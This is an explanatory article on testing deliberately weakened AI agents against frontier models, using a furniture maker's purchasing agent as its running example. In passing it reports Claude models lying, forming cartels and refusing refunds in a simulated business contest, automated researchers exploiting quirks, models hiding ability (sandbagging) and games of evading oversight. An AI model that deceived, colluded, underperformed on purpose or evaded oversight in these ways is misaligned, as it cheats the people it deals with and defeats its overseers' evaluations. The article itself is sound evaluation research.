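# Testing weakened AI agents against frontier models to anticipate future capability gaps

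## Why test a weaker version of an agent against a stronger model

A weakened-agent test is a way to find out how an AI agent will cope with partners more capable than any that exist when it is released. The tester deliberately makes the agent less capable, or uses a smaller version of it, and has it interact with one of the strongest current models. The gap in ability between the two stands in for the gap the full-strength agent will face later. No standard protocol seems to exist. The test's parts come from research on how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, how agents bargain with and influence one another, and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

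Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy packaging. The agent asks suppliers for quotes, makes counter-offers and signs contracts up to a spending limit. The maker has tested it against the sellers' agents now on the market, and it did fine. Next year, one supplier switches to a sales agent that runs on a better model. The purchasing agent hasn't changed, but it may now pay more per box, reveal the highest price it is allowed to accept, or agree to a delivery clause whose cost shows up only months later.

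Testing a weaker agent against a stronger model simulates a situation only slightly ahead of current practice. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart has deployed agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Having a weaker model also seems to cost users money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings, people whose agents ran on the smaller of two models got worse deals and did not notice. As recently as 2025, *The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of buyers' and sellers' agents in consumer markets, noted that few studies had analysed how agents' abilities affect the outcome.

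### The agents and the gap between them

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent as a large language model plus the software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, take it and observe the outcome. That software also gives the model its tools and memory. An agent's ability therefore depends on both the model and the software, so a tester can weaken the agent by limiting either one.

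The agent under test is the furniture maker's purchasing agent at the strength it will have when deployed. A weakened agent is a smaller, older or deliberately handicapped version that takes its place in the experiment. A handicap is a restriction that weakens the agent, such as a smaller budget for reasoning before each reply. A partner is any other agent that the tested agent deals with, including a supplier's agent that bargains hard, a logistics agent working toward the same delivery, and a swindler. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at the time of the test.

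The capability gap is the difference in ability between two agents on a stated scale. The scale matters because general ability predicts bargaining results only in some cases. Liang and Xu found that the more capable model took the larger share of the gains when both models came from the same developer's family, but not reliably when they came from different developers. The same gap can occur at different absolute levels of ability, such as between two novices or between two experts.

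Exploitation is harm to an agent or its user caused by a more capable partner taking advantage of the agent. If the buyer's agent overpays because of its own arithmetic mistake, and the seller's agent neither caused the mistake nor took advantage of it, the loss results from ordinary error rather than exploitation.

### Why the real test has to wait

Next year's sellers' agents do not exist yet, so nobody can test against them. Even today's are hard to get hold of because they belong to other companies. As Reid and colleagues point out, a deploying organisation can neither look inside them nor place them in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. On the open internet, it may not know in advance which agents its own will meet. What it does learn becomes outdated. Their example is a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents, and six months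 later competes with dozens of them for scarce slots.

When a company can't run joint tests with other companies, Reid and colleagues suggest building a range of plausible partners to test against, which could include copies of the company's own agent. They warn that such a test depends strongly on the tester's assumptions about how the other side's agents work. Testing against copies would let the furniture maker see how its purchasing agent handles an unfamiliar partner, but not a more capable one, because a copy is exactly as capable as the original.

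The maker could also wait, watch the contracts and step in when prices drift, but it would then be learning from real losses. If the firm is anything like the employees in Anthropic's marketplace, it may not recognise them as losses. The remaining option is to reproduce the gap without the future model. Since a tester can't make the seller's agent better than the best model available, the easy way to do this is to make the buyer's agent worse.

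### Sandwiching

The idea of setting a weaker party beside a present-day model comes from work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study it in 2021, under the name sandwiching. (Irving and Askell had prefigured the idea in 2019, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the same problem.)

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the sandwiching proposal in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* and describe its three roles. The non-experts understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it. The model has most of that skill or knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The experts can do the task and judge whether somebody else has done it. The proposal is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the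 two groups of people.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get dependable medical advice from a language model trained on a great deal of medical research, along with plenty of material that is outdated or wrong. They may prompt or train the model however they like and compare its answers with one another, but they may not consult clinicians or medical textbooks. Once they are satisfied, clinicians review the result.

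The clinicians have to stay out until the end. If they helped earlier, the non-experts would no longer be facing a model that knows more than they can check. At the end, the clinicians judge the advice before any patient acts on it. Without that judgement, the researchers couldn't distinguish a group that had obtained sound advice from one that had believed confident nonsense, since both would report success. In the full design, the researchers then revise the supervision method and the non-experts try again, until a method works on the first attempt without expert correction.

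Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler trial with multiple-choice questions, so they could check answers against a key instead of relying on experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of specialised exams, and others were about a story of about 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

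Each task had five participants, and on each task the researchers left out one who had beaten the model's best result without any help. On the exam questions, that person scored 84%, against 57% for the other four. Participants were supposed to be weaker than the model, and the researchers found these exceptions only because they had also tested everyone without its help.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to software. A user without development expertise tries to get a requirements document from a strong model, and an expert who did not help produce the document evaluates it.

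### Replacing the human with a weaker model

Experiments with people can take weeks to set up, and a single question may take a participant tens of minutes. Artificial sandwiching shortens a trial of a new method to hours by replacing the non-expert with a second language model that is too weak to do the task alone. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones over an exam question, or a model that can take in only a short text might cross-examine one that has access to all of a long text.

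Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using a weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors. A model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) taught one with four billion, which represented a future model more capable than its supervisors. The score was the share of the performance gap that the training closed, from 0 if the larger model did no better than its teacher to 1 if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, reached 0.97 after five further days.

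Anthropic then tried the best method on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company thinks the roughness of the trial may explain this, but it also notes that the automated researchers tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they worked with. Whatever the reason, a striking result on a small pair of models did not recur at full scale, which should concern anyone who uses weaker models as stand-ins for stronger ones.

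A weak model can also be a poor stand-in for a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Weaker AI models acting as judges made no comparable gain in most settings. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

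### What changes when the weaker party is on trial

A weakened-agent test keeps the three places and fills them differently.

| | Sandwiching | Artificial sandwiching | Weakened-agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker party | Non-expert people | A weaker model in place of the people | A weakened version of the agent under test |
| Stronger party | A capable but unreliable model | A capable but unreliable model | A frontier model acting as partner |
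| Checker | Experts, at the end | Usually an answer key | The experimenter, who holds the true facts |
| Question | Can people supervise the model? | Would this method of supervision work? | What does the partner do to the agent? |

In sandwiching, the weaker party is an overseer, and the researchers want to know whether it can get good work out of the model. The furniture maker wants to know what happens to its own agent and has no stake in whether the seller's agent does good work. The finding of Carro and colleagues is less troubling here because an AI agent is standing in for a better version of itself, rather than for a person. The remaining doubt is whether the weaker version fails in the same ways as the better one.

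Opposed interests also remove a problem with artificial sandwiching. If a small model and a large one differ only in ability, the small one does best by handing over the task and accepting the result, and researchers learn nothing about oversight. They have to create a conflict, for instance by instructing the large model to argue for a wrong answer. A buyer and a seller already have a conflict. Each extra dollar on the price goes from the buyer to the seller, so an agent that simply defers to its partner loses money. With a partner that shares the agent's aims, such as the logistics agent, the tester would still have to create a conflict.

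The experimenter can judge the result in place of experts, without being smarter than the frontier model, because the experimenter wrote the instructions for both sides. Suppose that in a staged negotiation the seller's agent may go as low as $8 a box and the buyer's agent as high as $12. If the weakened buyer's agent agrees to pay $11.80 and reports a success, the experimenter knows that the seller's agent could have gone $3.80 lower. The experimenter can also run the full-strength buyer's agent through the same negotiation and see whether it gets $10. This check covers only the facts that the experimenter has fixed, so it works much better for a price than for a year-long partnership in which nobody can say what a fair result would have been.

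### The inference and its assumption

The reasoning from the test to the future goes like this:

1. Next year's partner will exceed the agent under test by a certain capability gap.
2. Today's frontier model exceeds the weakened agent by the same gap, because the tester chose the handicap to make it so.
3. In trials, the frontier model exploits the weakened agent in certain ways and at a certain rate.
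4. Outcomes depend on the capability gap between two agents and not on their absolute level.
5. Therefore next year's partner will exploit the agent under test in much the same ways and at about the same rate.

Suppose the purchasing agent scores 100 on a suitable scale, today's best model scores 110, and the maker expects sellers' agents to score 130 next year. To reproduce that 30-point gap, the tester weakens the purchasing agent to 80 and tests it against the model at 110. Let R(b, s) be the rate at which a seller's agent of ability s exploits a buyer's agent of ability b. The maker wants to know R(100, 130) and can measure R(80, 110). The two are equal if R depends only on the difference s − b.

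The inference depends on step 4, the gap-only assumption, which could fail in either direction. An agent at 80 may be too weak to follow the contract, in which case the test makes the future look worse than it will be. In Liang and Xu's trials, models in the lowest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while flagship models never did. Or a model at 130 may be able to persuade in ways that no model at 110 can, and that the purchasing agent's extra 20 points don't protect it against. The test then makes the future look safer than it will be.

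A tester can probe the assumption by pitting an agent at level 60 against a model at 90, then 70 against 100, then 80 against 110, which keeps the gap at 30 while both levels rise. If the rate of exploitation stays steady, that would be some reason to expect weaknesses found in agents of one scale to recur in agents of another. Predicting the result for 100 against 130 would still mean extrapolating past the strongest model anyone has tried.

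### Steps in running a test

1. Describe the deployment, and write down beforehand what will count as exploitation and how much of it is too much.
2. Estimate the capability gap that the agent will meet during its time in service, on a scale that bears on the task.
3. Weaken the agent until its distance from a current frontier model matches that gap. Measure it alone to confirm that it can still do the job.
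4. Give each side its goals and its private facts, and run the pairing many times.
5. Run the full-strength agent against the same frontier model, and weakened agents against each other, for comparison.
6. Score the outcomes against the true facts, and read the transcripts to tell exploitation from ordinary mistakes.
7. Repeat with the same gap at other absolute levels before making any forecast about the agent under test.

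## Measuring the capability gap and choosing its size

The scores of 100, 110 and 130 in the purchasing example were made up. To run the test, the furniture maker needs a real scale that covers its own agent, the weakened version and the frontier model. A ten-point gap should mean about the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale, or the gap in the test won't match the future gap it represents. The scale also needs enough past results to suggest how next year's sellers will score. No existing scale does all of this well.

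### Parameter counts and benchmark scores

Counting parameters is the easiest way to rank models, and it can work within one generation of one family. Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115, 125 and 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. The method fails across generations. Google's Gemma 4, from April 2026, scores 142 with 31 billion parameters, a thirteenth of the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. Many developers also keep the parameter counts of their best models secret.

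A benchmark score, the share of test questions a model gets right, is closer to what the maker cares about, but percentage points are uneven units. A model that improves from 62% to 80% roughly halves its errors, from 38 in a hundred to 20. One that improves from 80% to 98% cuts them by nine tenths. Log-odds take account of this. For a score p between 0 and 1,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the capability gap between models that score a and b is logit(a) − logit(b). Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured the gap between attacking and defending models this way. A score of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39 and a score of 0.62 has 0.49, so the gap is 0.90. Between 0.98 and 0.80, also 18 points apart, it is 2.51.

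The same stretching makes the measure unstable on saturated benchmarks, where models score close to the maximum. Going from 80% to 81% adds 0.06 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. On a 500-question test, that last step is five questions, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for it. Chance also matters more at high scores, as the standard error of the log-odds on such a test is about 0.11 at 80% and 0.32 at 98%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. The bottom of the scale has a similar problem, since a model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25% however little it knows.

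The weakened agent and the frontier model should both score well above guessing and well below full marks on the same benchmark. Such a benchmark can be hard to find when the capability gap is wide. Epoch AI publishes a chart that helps, with a curve for each benchmark showing the score Epoch AI expects from a model at each level of general ability. The shallower the curve, the wider the range of ability over which the benchmark can separate models.

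### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from contests rather than exams. If the agent has rating E_a and its partner E_p, the agent's expected chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_p − E_a) / 400))

Under the Elo formula, an agent rated 100 points below its opponent wins about 36% of the time, one 200 points below wins 24%, and one 400 points below wins 9%. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so it predicts the same result for 1,000 against 1,400 as for 2,000 against 2,400. That makes Elo convenient for this test, but because the formula assumes that only the gap matters, it can't serve as evidence that the assumption is true.

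General Elo ratings for language models come from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used these ratings as an admittedly imperfect measure of general intelligence. Some of the weaker models in their data did not fit the expected pattern, possibly because voters had rewarded answers they liked rather than intelligence. Similarly, a pleasant manner might raise the purchasing agent's rating without getting the maker a lower price on boxes.

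The maker could instead rate skill at the task itself. Engels and colleagues did this for contests in which one AI tries to evade oversight and another tries to stop it. They ran every pairing of models, recorded how often each side won, and fitted ratings to the results. They gave each model a separate rating for each role, because a model that is good at evading oversight may not be good at enforcing it. Similarly, a model could be better at selling than at buying.

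Bargaining has no natural winner, so the tester has to define one. In the staged negotiation with a range of $8 to $12, a price below $10 could count as a win for the buyer. This rule discards information, since paying $10.10 and paying $11.80 both count as losses. Still, a task rating measures bargaining skill directly, and Liang and Xu found that general ability doesn't always predict that skill.

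A task rating has no published trend, because nobody tracks how fast models improve at selling packaging. The maker can build a rough one by running the seller's agent on models released over the past two years and plotting their seller ratings against release date.

### Composite indices and task lengths

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, so it can compare models released so far apart that any single benchmark would have saturated. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a site that charts the index, notes that only the differences between scores are meaningful, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates. Testers should therefore take all scores from the same version of the index where possible.

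In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model for its ECI scores. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Testers can use these probabilities to check whether a small gap exists.

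Another index can give a different answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its Intelligence Index in September. A high score on a general index doesn't guarantee competence at a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

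Task length is the other common measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

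Horizons grow exponentially, so a gap between them makes sense only on a logarithmic scale, which Epoch AI uses when it compares measures of progress. The simplest way to measure the gap is to count doublings, so a model with an eight-hour horizon is three doublings ahead of one with a one-hour horizon. METR (2026) estimated that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about four times a year.

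This measure has become less reliable at the top of its range, which is the part a test depends on. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models solve more of the tasks. For example, when METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

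METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and a negotiation is messy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with those OpenAI and Google report from work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the purchasing agent, the ECI is the better starting point, with task ratings as a check.

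### Where extra ability stops mattering

A gap in general ability hurts the furniture maker only if it produces a gap in bargaining skill. Engels and colleagues describe the relation between the two as a curve with three phases. Below a minimum general ability, g₁, a model can't do the task, and slightly more ability doesn't help; their example is a toddler, who never wins at chess. From g₁ to a second threshold, g₂, skill rises in a straight line, which they adopt as a simplification. Above g₂ there is nothing left to gain, as when two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw. If g is general ability and E(g) is the Elo rating at the task, then

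- E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

where α = (E₂ − E₁) / (g₂ − g₁) is the number of points of task skill that each point of general ability brings.

They checked the curve on a simple game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because the opponent can't get past 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers. Language models wrote programs that played the game against each other. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and flattened again once models had found the winning strategy.

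In a weakened-agent test, both agents should be in a range where skill at the task rises with general ability. In the earlier example, a weakened agent at 80 faces a model at 110 to represent 100 against 130. Assume each point of general ability adds one point of skill, except that skill at selling boxes stops rising at 105. The sellers at 110 and 130 then both have a skill of 105, so the test shows a skill gap of 25 when the real gap will be 5, which exaggerates the danger. Now suppose selling skill has no ceiling, but buying skill is flat below 90. The weakened agent has a buying skill of 90, so the test shows a gap of 20 instead of 30. The weakened agent may still lose a lot of money, because an agent below 90 also makes blunders that the agent it represents would not.

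Even when both agents are on the rising part, the same general gap need not produce the same skill gap. Let each point of general ability bring α_s points of selling skill and α_b points of buying skill. If the buyer's ability is b and the seller's is b + G, the seller's advantage in skill is

constant + α_s·G + (α_s − α_b)·b

The last term disappears only if the two slopes are equal. With slopes of 1.2 and 1.0, moving from a buyer at 80 to a buyer at 100 adds 4 points to the seller's advantage, even though the general gap stays at 30. Engels and colleagues found unequal slopes in several of their oversight games, so a tester shouldn't assume the slopes are equal.

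A short pilot can show whether an agent is in a range where a change in ability has little effect on the price. The tester runs the planned weakened agent against the frontier model, then repeats the trial with slightly stronger and slightly weaker versions of the agent. If the prices barely change, the weakened agent is probably on the floor. The tester can also run the agent against a simple scripted seller that lowers its price by a fixed amount each round. An agent that can't close a sensible deal with the script lacks the minimum ability for the task. To look for a ceiling, the tester replaces the frontier model with a somewhat weaker one. If the weaker seller does just as well, the extra ability makes no difference in this negotiation, perhaps because the staged task is too simple.

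The pilot needs enough runs to tell a flat curve from noise. If exploitation occurs in about 40% of negotiations, 100 runs of each version give a standard error of about 7 percentage points on the difference between two versions, so a real difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 400 runs each, the standard error is about 3.5 points. A tester with results from a dozen or more models can also follow Engels and colleagues, who fitted both a straight line and a line that levels off, then chose between them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter.

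A pilot cannot detect a ceiling that lies between today's best model and next year's. If such a ceiling exists, the test will overstate the danger.

### From service life to gap

Once the scale is settled, the size of the gap follows from how long the agent will be in use. Let A be the score of the agent under test, F the score of today's frontier model, r the yearly rate of frontier progress and T the service life in years. By the end of its service the agent will face a gap of

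G = (F − A) + r × T

To reproduce that gap against today's frontier model, the weakened agent needs a score of

W = F − G = A − r × T

F drops out. The tester has to set the agent back by as much as the frontier will advance, wherever the frontier is now.

T runs from the date of the test until the maker replaces the agent's model. If the maker plans to move to a newer model every six months, T is six months, even if the product stays on sale for five years. The formula also assumes the supplier will use the best model available. Many suppliers will use something cheaper, so G is a cautious estimate for an ordinary supplier.

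The rate r is the least certain part. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.) The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier non-reasoning models. It predicted a record of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, which is about five months ahead of the line.

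That could be a lucky release or a sign that the line has become too flat. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence for a steeper line. Its main estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

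Public scores fit the estimate, though. Anthropic's best ECI score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. It then rose to 174 in November 2026, or 24 points a year. The second rate is probably a little high because the period it covers ends with a record-setting model.

### A worked example

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on Claude Opus 5, which scores 161.6 on the ECI, and the maker will use it for a year. The agent is already about 12 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174. The maker tries three rates of frontier progress: 6 points a year (the old trend) as a slow case, 14 (the current trend), and 28 (double the current trend) as a fast case.

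| Frontier progress in the year | Gap at the end of the year | Score needed for the weakened agent | Closest Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 162 | Claude Opus 5 itself (161.6) |
| 6 points | 18 | 156 | Claude Opus 4.7 (155.9) |
| 14 points | 26 | 148 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) |
| 28 points | 40 | 134 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (134.3) |

In the first row, the full-strength agent faces today's best model, a test the maker needs to run anyway for comparison. The second row also comes close to the six-month mark on the current trend, when the frontier will have advanced 7 points. Spacing the tests more finely would add little, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Opus 5 alone spans 5.8 points, from 158.9 to 164.7.

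The last column only shows what these scores look like in practice. Using an older model is one of several ways to produce a weakened agent, and the developer may have withdrawn that model. A handicapped version of Claude Opus 5 would have no published score, so whoever made it would have to benchmark it.

The model in the bottom row is the most likely to fail the pilot, because a model from 2024 may not be able to handle the contract at all. If a weakened agent needs a score of at least g₁ to do the job, the longest service life the test can represent is (A − g₁) / r. If g₁ is 143, that allows for 18.6 points of progress, or about 16 months at 14 points a year and 8 months at 28. At the faster rate, the maker would have to plan on replacing the model or repeating the test within 8 months.

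## Ways to weaken an agent and what each one changes

If the frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, the furniture maker has to weaken its purchasing agent from about 162 to 148 to represent one year of progress. Several handicaps could do this, but two weakened agents with the same score may negotiate differently. For example, switching to a different model may also change the safety training, while reducing the reasoning budget leaves the training the same but makes the agent check its work less.

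### A smaller model of the same family

The easiest way to weaken an agent is to switch it from Claude Opus to Sonnet or Haiku and leave its instructions, tools and memory as they are. Project Deal compared two models from one developer in this way. The smaller model usually has a similar style, but it knows and understands less, which is the kind of weakness the agent under test will have relative to future partners.

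A smaller sibling's safety training may also differ, making it more or less aligned, meaning reliable in behaving as its developer intends. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 less aligned than its more capable recent Opus and Mythos models. But in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, Haiku 4.5 compared favourably on many alignment measures with the larger Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. So if a smaller sibling tells the seller its highest acceptable price, the maker can't be sure whether lower ability or different training caused it.

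Developers usually sell only a few sizes of each model, so switching to a smaller one gives only coarse control over the agent's score. The next size down may miss the target score by ten points.

### An earlier generation

An older model of the same class gives the tester more scores to choose from. Of the stand-ins in the earlier table, Claude Opus 4.7 is in the same class as the agent's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is both older and smaller, so it could have the side effects of both handicaps.

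Safety also changes between generations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, and that it resists prompt injection (commands hidden in text the agent reads) better than Opus 5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a similar gain in resistance for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that when Opus 5.5 was tested as a coding and computer-use agent, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

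Training can also change how a model does business. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes how Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training aimed at business tasks and at resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. An older Claude model might therefore bargain more ruthlessly than the weaker agent it stands in for, and lose less money than expected for its ability.

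Token budgets may also need adjusting, because model generations differ in how they divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the same long prompt takes about 1.25 times as many tokens in Haiku 5.5 as in Haiku 4.5. A limit of 10,000 tokens therefore allows the newer model about a fifth less text.

### A smaller reasoning budget

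Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. Haiku 5.5 has five levels, from low to max, and no way to turn reasoning off. Lowering the effort doesn't change the model's weights, so the weakened agent has the same knowledge and safety training as the agent under test.

However, effort affects how an agent works as well as how well it does. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels in eight models and found that at higher levels, agents checked their own work more and looked for existing answers more often. In one set of software repair tasks where the project's history happened to contain the official fix, GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. A low-effort purchasing agent might fail to check a delivery clause, as a less capable agent would, but it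 might also fail to look up what other firms pay, which a less capable agent at full effort would do.

Agents can compensate for lost reasoning by taking more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. In a negotiation, turning off reasoning may therefore weaken the agent less than expected unless the tester also limits turns and tool calls.

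Lowering reasoning effort also weakens some models more than others. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a study of reasoning problems, GPT-5-nano solved 52% of an easy set with minimal reasoning and 96% with a high budget, while GPT-5 and o3, already at 97%, gained at most 3 points. A harder set might have shown a bigger effect on those two models. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that two GPT-OSS models used almost the same number of tokens on arithmetic at low and high effort. They concluded that the setting works more as an upper limit than as a control on how much the model reasons. Before relying on the effort setting, a tester should count the tokens and confirm that the agent's score has fallen.

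Lowering a model's reasoning effort can also make it less safe, even though its weights stay the same. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-oss-120b on harmful requests split into parts and scattered through a long text. The model behaved more safely with more effort at every text length. A low-effort buyer might similarly miss a trap that a seller has spread over several clauses.

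Reasoning may also make models less generous. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models free-rode more than other models in public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o and earned more when the two played in the same group. These studies compared different models, so differences in training may explain some of the effect. If reasoning itself is part of the cause, a low-effort buyer may make concessions out of generosity, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the buyer was exploited.

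### Less context, memory, tools or turns

Restricting the software around the model also leaves the weights unchanged, and testers can do it in very small steps. For example, they can lower the agent's turn limit from 20 to 19, or show it the last five messages instead of the last six. They can also take away its calculator or its notes on past suppliers.

Restricting an agent causes particular kinds of failure. For example, a buyer agent that sees only the last six messages may lose track of an offer the seller made earlier. It may also lose the instruction never to reveal its price limit, in which case the test has removed a safeguard along with some ability. To avoid this, the tester can keep the instructions in view and shorten only the conversation history.

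Small changes to the software can also weaken an agent more than intended. In an early study of agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, METR ran one model in its own simple agent software and in two open-source alternatives, and the model did noticeably worse in the alternatives. METR also used the completed runs to calculate how its agents would have done with smaller token budgets. It could do this because it hadn't told the agents about any limit. An agent that knows its limit may plan around it, so the maker has to decide whether to tell the buyer how many turns it has left.

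### Lower precision and added noise

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of 16 values. Anyone who can download a model can make such a copy, but people outside Anthropic can't make one of Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights.

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, is a poor handicap because it can change a model's safety without weakening it much. Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a 4-bit copy is nearly as capable as the original. Yet Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around safety training) fell by 10.3 percentage points after quantization to 4 bits. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, was more likely than the original to continue a harmful reply when Kaya supplied the first words.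 The increase was 6.2 points according to an automated judge and 19.4 according to human labels.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found that output quality held steady or improved in nine of 51 combinations of model and format, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Switching to a different model can change refusal rates more than quantization does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), refusal rates on medical requests ranged from 10% to 75% across five models, a wider range than quantization caused in any one of them.

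Testers can also add random noise to the weights, in any amount. Kaya found that noise of the same size as the rounding error changed refusals by several points in individual copies, but the average change was close to zero. Several noisy copies would therefore represent the original's safety better than one quantized copy. But noise doesn't always weaken a model. It can also disrupt a model's attempt to hide ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) showed that noise fully restored Mistral Large's scores on a set of maths problems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later found that noise could also raise the scores of a model that was hiding nothing.

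### Training that hides an ability

To study whether evaluators could recover hidden abilities, Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The same method would produce a weakened agent. The tester would collect the weaker model's replies in practice negotiations and train the agent to reproduce them when the password is missing. With the password, the same agent would serve as the full-strength comparison.

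*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes an exercise in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Methods that relied on accuracy alone failed because the underperforming models' scores were so similar to those of weaker models.

The ability is still there, though, and Roger found that further training on a few good demonstrations often restored it fully. A negotiation exposes the buyer to many examples of skilled bargaining by a frontier model without retraining it, and nobody seems to have tested whether that exposure can restore any of the ability. The extra training could also alter safety behaviour. This method is now mostly of historical interest, and a tester who can use the weaker model has little reason to train an imitation of it.

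### Withheld information

The tester can also leave the model unchanged and give the agent fewer facts. For example, the tester might withhold the market price of cardboard or other suppliers' offers from the buyer. This handicap is easy to adjust one fact at a time.

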